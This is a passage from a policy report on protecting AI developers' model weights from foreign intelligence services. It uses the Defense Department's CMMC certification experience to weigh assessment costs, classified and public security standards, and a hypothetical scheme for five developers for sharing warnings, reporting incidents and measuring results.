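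The department estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor, but it assumed that the company already met the 110 requirements. The Small Business Administration's estimate was about $593,800. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, reports that the same agency put the cost with only a self-assessment at about $388,600. On those figures, the suspension saves a small company about $205,000, or roughly a third of the cost.

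The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies that would otherwise pay for an assessment have an obvious reason to support it, while The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, has the opposite interest. The Cyber AB defended its market-based approach in its response but agreed that the scheme should cut unnecessary cost and paperwork. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed loosening the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, 2026).

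Self-assessment remains a weak check. In August 2026, contractors doubted their own scores even as the scores reached a record high (Poireault, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, 2026). By late October, the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

### Could classified intelligence set a required level for AI companies?

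The government knows more than AI developers do about what foreign intelligence services can break into, which may be a reason to base the developers' security requirements on classified intelligence. If classified reports showed that a foreign service could defeat a particular defense, officials would require a better one.

The defense system's requirements are unclassified, and they need to be, because most of the engineers who would have to carry them out have no clearance. A developer also needs to know what a rule requires before it can estimate the cost or argue that the rule is mistaken. If the government kept the evidence secret, Larkfield could not tell whether officials had good grounds or were just being cautious.

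Secret evidence can influence a public rule. Level 3 of the certification scheme adds 24 requirements from a public NIST document on resisting skilled, persistent attackers, usually states. An official who has read the intelligence could propose a similar rule for AI, such as requiring two approvals each time a model's weights are copied, and publish it without revealing which intelligence service prompted it. Outside experts could judge whether the rule was practical, even if they could not check the threat.

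The main problem in defense was that many contractors failed to meet the 110 security requirements, even though they could read them all, because security costs money and nobody checked. Better intelligence would not have solved this. When the Department of Defense tried to check, it ran into the cost of assessments and a shortage of assessors. A required security level for AI developers would also need enforcement, however good the intelligence is.

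The shortage, at least, would be much less of a problem with five companies, because one government team could assess each of them every year. The team would need people who understand AI data centers. Larkfield might also object to giving officials such close access to its systems.

Using the same channel for sharing and enforcement could also discourage reporting. If Larkfield's report of a failed attack could lead to a stricter requirement or a fine, its lawyers would advise it to report less. This risk doesn't rule out a shared channel, since DCISE receives contractors' mandatory reports and companies still join the voluntary program. But many of the mandatory reports are late and incomplete. It would be safer to keep a developer's voluntary reports away from the officials who assess that developer, as the department keeps security scores out of the program.

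Section 1513 of the 2026 defense policy act, in force since December 2025, already requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must then add the framework to its contract rules and the certification scheme, so that it binds contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), in *CMMC for AI?*).

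This is the most direct route to a required level for AI developers, but it depends on a certification scheme whose outside checks the department has suspended. It also may not cover a model that a developer keeps for internal use and never sells to the military. The existing clause has a gap too, because under the rule in the Federal Register (2016), the department does not use it in contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include an ordinary chatbot subscription.

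Public standards also change slowly. Contractors still follow the 2020 version of the NIST standard, although NIST issued a new one in 2024. A fixed standard could set the minimum requirements, and classified warnings could address new methods of attack.

### A design for five developers

This design covers Larkfield and four other hypothetical developers. All numbers are invented unless they come from earlier in the report. Each developer signs the same agreement with the government, and none needs a defense contract. A separate public standard sets the minimum security requirements.

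Ten people at each developer get clearances, for a total of 50:

| Role | People at each developer | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and head of security | 2 | A briefing every three months on what attackers want |
| Network security analysts | 4 | Classified reports on attackers' methods |
| Investigators of insider threats | 2 | Reports on how foreign services recruit staff |
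| Engineers who run the weight servers | 2 | Urgent warnings, so that they can say what is practical |

The developers' cleared staff read classified material in nearby government offices, so the developers don't need to store any. Uncleared security staff, whatever their citizenship, automatically receive unclassified indicators, with a sentence on why each group matters. The developers may pass the indicators on to their suppliers.

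Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has stolen passwords from a company that maintains data centers. The service plans to use them to copy model weights from two of the five developers. The agency's report is Secret because it would reveal an intercepted conversation. The warning then goes through these steps:

1. Within four hours, a government analyst writes an unclassified instruction: replace every maintenance password on the weight servers within 24 hours, and require two approvals for any large transfer out. The instruction leaves out the foreign service, the maintenance company and the intercept.
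2. Cleared engineers from two developers check that uncleared colleagues can carry it out without stopping an important training run.
3. The government sends the same instruction to all five developers, so that it does not reveal which two are targets.
4. Larkfield's uncleared engineers replace the passwords. They do not learn the reason, but the company has agreed in advance to carry out such instructions or explain quickly why it can't.
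5. Larkfield's cleared analysts take a copy of the past 90 days' login records to the government office and search it there for the details in the Secret report.

Aldergate could not load a classified domain name into its ordinary firewall, but a company can take its own unclassified records to a classified system. The agreement would have to forbid the government from keeping a copy, because the records contain information about Larkfield's staff.

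An insider could still notice the sudden order and warn the foreign service. Larkfield replaces passwords at short notice once a month as a drill, so that a real instruction looks like another drill. The drills take some of the engineers' time, but they are also decent security practice.

Some instructions will be impossible to write without exposing the source. If the agency wants to withhold an instruction, a senior official has to sign the refusal within 24 hours and reconsider it each week.

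In return, each developer sends a short report within 24 hours of finding a serious attack and a fuller one within 30 days. The reports cover attempts to access the model weights, suspected recruiters who approach employees, job applicants with false identities, and groups of accounts that seem to be copying a model. The House Armed Services Committee has considered a separate Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could take reports of faults in the models.

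The government shows the text of a warning to the developer that reported the attack before sending it to the other four developers. The reporting developer has two hours to remove identifying details, but it cannot block the warning.

An independent reviewer with a clearance then measures whether any of this is useful:

- For indicators, the reviewer counts how many each developer did not already have, and how many arrived before the attackers used them.
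- For urgent warnings, the reviewer records the hours from the first Secret report to the instruction, and from the instruction to the completed change.
- Before each briefing, every developer gives the reviewer a sealed list of the security changes it already plans. A change made after the briefing counts as a possible benefit only if it was not on the list.
- Twice a year, testers try to reach the weights by a method from a recent briefing. The reviewer compares the results with those of a test before the briefing.

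The number of thefts would be a poor measure of whether the arrangement works. If each of the five developers has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the arrangement halves the risk, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a year without a theft is likely in either case. The randomized trial of contractors needed about 430 companies in each group to detect a difference of this size. Five developers would need 86 years with the arrangement and another 86 without it to provide as much data.
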